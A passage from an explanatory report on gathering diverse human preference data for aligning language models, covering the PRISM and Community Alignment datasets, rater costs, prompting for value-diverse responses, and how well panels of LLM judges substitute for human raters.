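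Participants first filled in a survey about their backgrounds and what they wanted from a chatbot. They then chose whether to talk about something personal, something controversial or anything they liked. The conversation continued with whichever model's answer to the opening prompt got the highest score. The team needed at least 300 people each from Britain and the United States to get samples that roughly matched the two populations.

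Those samples show why the size and makeup of a panel matter. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a few participants pick one model for everyone, smaller groups were more likely to pick a model with lower average ratings. Groups from only one part of the population tended to choose a model that was worse for everyone else. Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45 percent of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

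PRISM's main limitation for measuring disagreement is that usually only one person judged each prompt. Its participants also all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), fills some of these gaps. In it, 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India made 233,319 choices, each among four responses. About two-thirds of the choices were in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 choices, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts.

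The prompts with ten or more participants account for at least 11 percent of all choices, close to the 10 percent of labels that Plan A assigns to repeated comparisons. The other choices added breadth and more information about individual tastes.

A data labeling platform hired the participants at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country. If each choice took five minutes, pay alone would total $540,000 to $1.75 million. A developer could spend far less by having 500 people judge 20 comparisons each, at three minutes per comparison. This would produce 10,000 labels, enough for ten on each of 1,000 comparisons. At $16 an hour, the labels would cost about $11,400 including the vendor's share, although finding and screening 500 new people could cost more than that.

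The team told participants to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. To maintain quality without penalizing unusual preferences, the team used a training phase, attention tests and human checks of written explanations.

### Responses that give people something to disagree about

Adding raters doesn't help if all the responses express the same values, because nobody can choose one that expresses different values. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in the five countries and compared their choices with the responses of 21 language models. People differed widely, while the English responses almost all leaned towards secular and individualistic values.

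Developers usually sample each response independently. In one study, an average of only 15 percent of sets of four responses sampled this way contained one with traditional values, such as an emphasis on religion or family duty. When researchers instead asked a model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the share rose to 60 percent. This change costs almost nothing, because it only alters the prompt that generates the responses.

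To test whether it helped with training, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the response that best matched a given value, then trained Llama models on those choices. A small Llama model trained to favor traditional values beat the original model in 49 percent of comparisons when the training responses were sampled independently, and in 81 percent when it was trained on the more diverse responses. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons, so the experiment shows that a model can learn a value when the data contains it, but doesn't show whether people with traditional values prefer the new model.

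A developer should record which responses it generated this way. People will probably disagree more about responses written to differ, so the developer can't use the rate of disagreement on them to estimate the rate on ordinary responses.

Panels have the clearest commercial precedent, since Meta built Community Alignment and OpenAI ran its collective alignment study. It is much less clear whether either company trains its commercial models on this kind of data. A panel lets a developer hear from people who disagree, but the company still has to decide what to do about the disagreement.

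### Simulated raters

A developer could try to replace human panels with many language models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* tested 32 models on three tasks about how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had already labeled each item. The paper compared the split in the models' labels on each item with the split in the people's labels, then calculated how many randomly chosen human labels would have come equally close to the people's split.

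Suppose 70 percent of people choose one of two labels. The expected squared error from asking $m$ of them is

$$\frac{1 - (0.7^2 + 0.3^2)}{m} = \frac{0.42}{m}$$

If 90 percent of the models choose that label, their squared error is $0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.08$. The panel is then as accurate as $0.42/0.08$, or about five, human labels on this item. The study applied the same idea to 1,000 items per task.

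On the three sentence tasks, the 32 models were worth 2.3, 3.4 and 3.8 human labels. On a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a somewhat different panel of 32 models was worth only 1.5. Adding more models would barely help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. The researchers estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth no more than about 4 human labels on any of the sentence tasks.

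Model labels may still be a bargain. At less than one cent per label, labels from 32 models cost under 32 cents. Between 2.3 and 3.8 labels from human generalists would cost about $2.60 to $4.30, if each took three minutes at $16 an hour and the developer also paid the vendor's share. But adding models can't give a developer the accuracy of ten human labels, and the models' shared errors could hide the same minority view on every item.

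Choosing models that differ from each other helps somewhat. In tests with panels of five and seven models, replacing up to two of the most accurate models with less accurate ones improved both the accuracy of the majority vote and the match with human opinion. The strongest models were partly redundant because they made similar errors.

The study didn't give these judges personas, such as a religious grandmother in rural Brazil, although simulated raters usually have them. Zhang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about whether personas would work. They argue that models have learned a wide range of values but express only some by default, which suggests that a persona could bring out the others. However, when they gave a large Llama model ten examples of responses with traditional values, it beat the original model on those values only 59 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent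 after training. With examples of values that emphasize economic and physical security, it won only 53 percent of the time.

Writing in the style of a group is also easier than predicting its members' choices. Raters' traits explained very little of how they scored in PluriHarms, so a short description of a person probably omits much of what makes their ratings distinctive. A panel of personas might produce a lot of disagreement that doesn't match the views of any real minority.

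Simulated raters avoid most of the cost and privacy risk of human panels, but the developer needs human labels to check their accuracy. Commercial developers already use models to label preferences, but it is unclear whether any use personas to represent divided opinion. Plan A's 1,000 comparisons would make a good test. The developer could identify raters who consistently side with the minority, give each persona a few of one rater's past choices, and check whether it predicts that rater's other labels better than a model that always picks the majority's answer.
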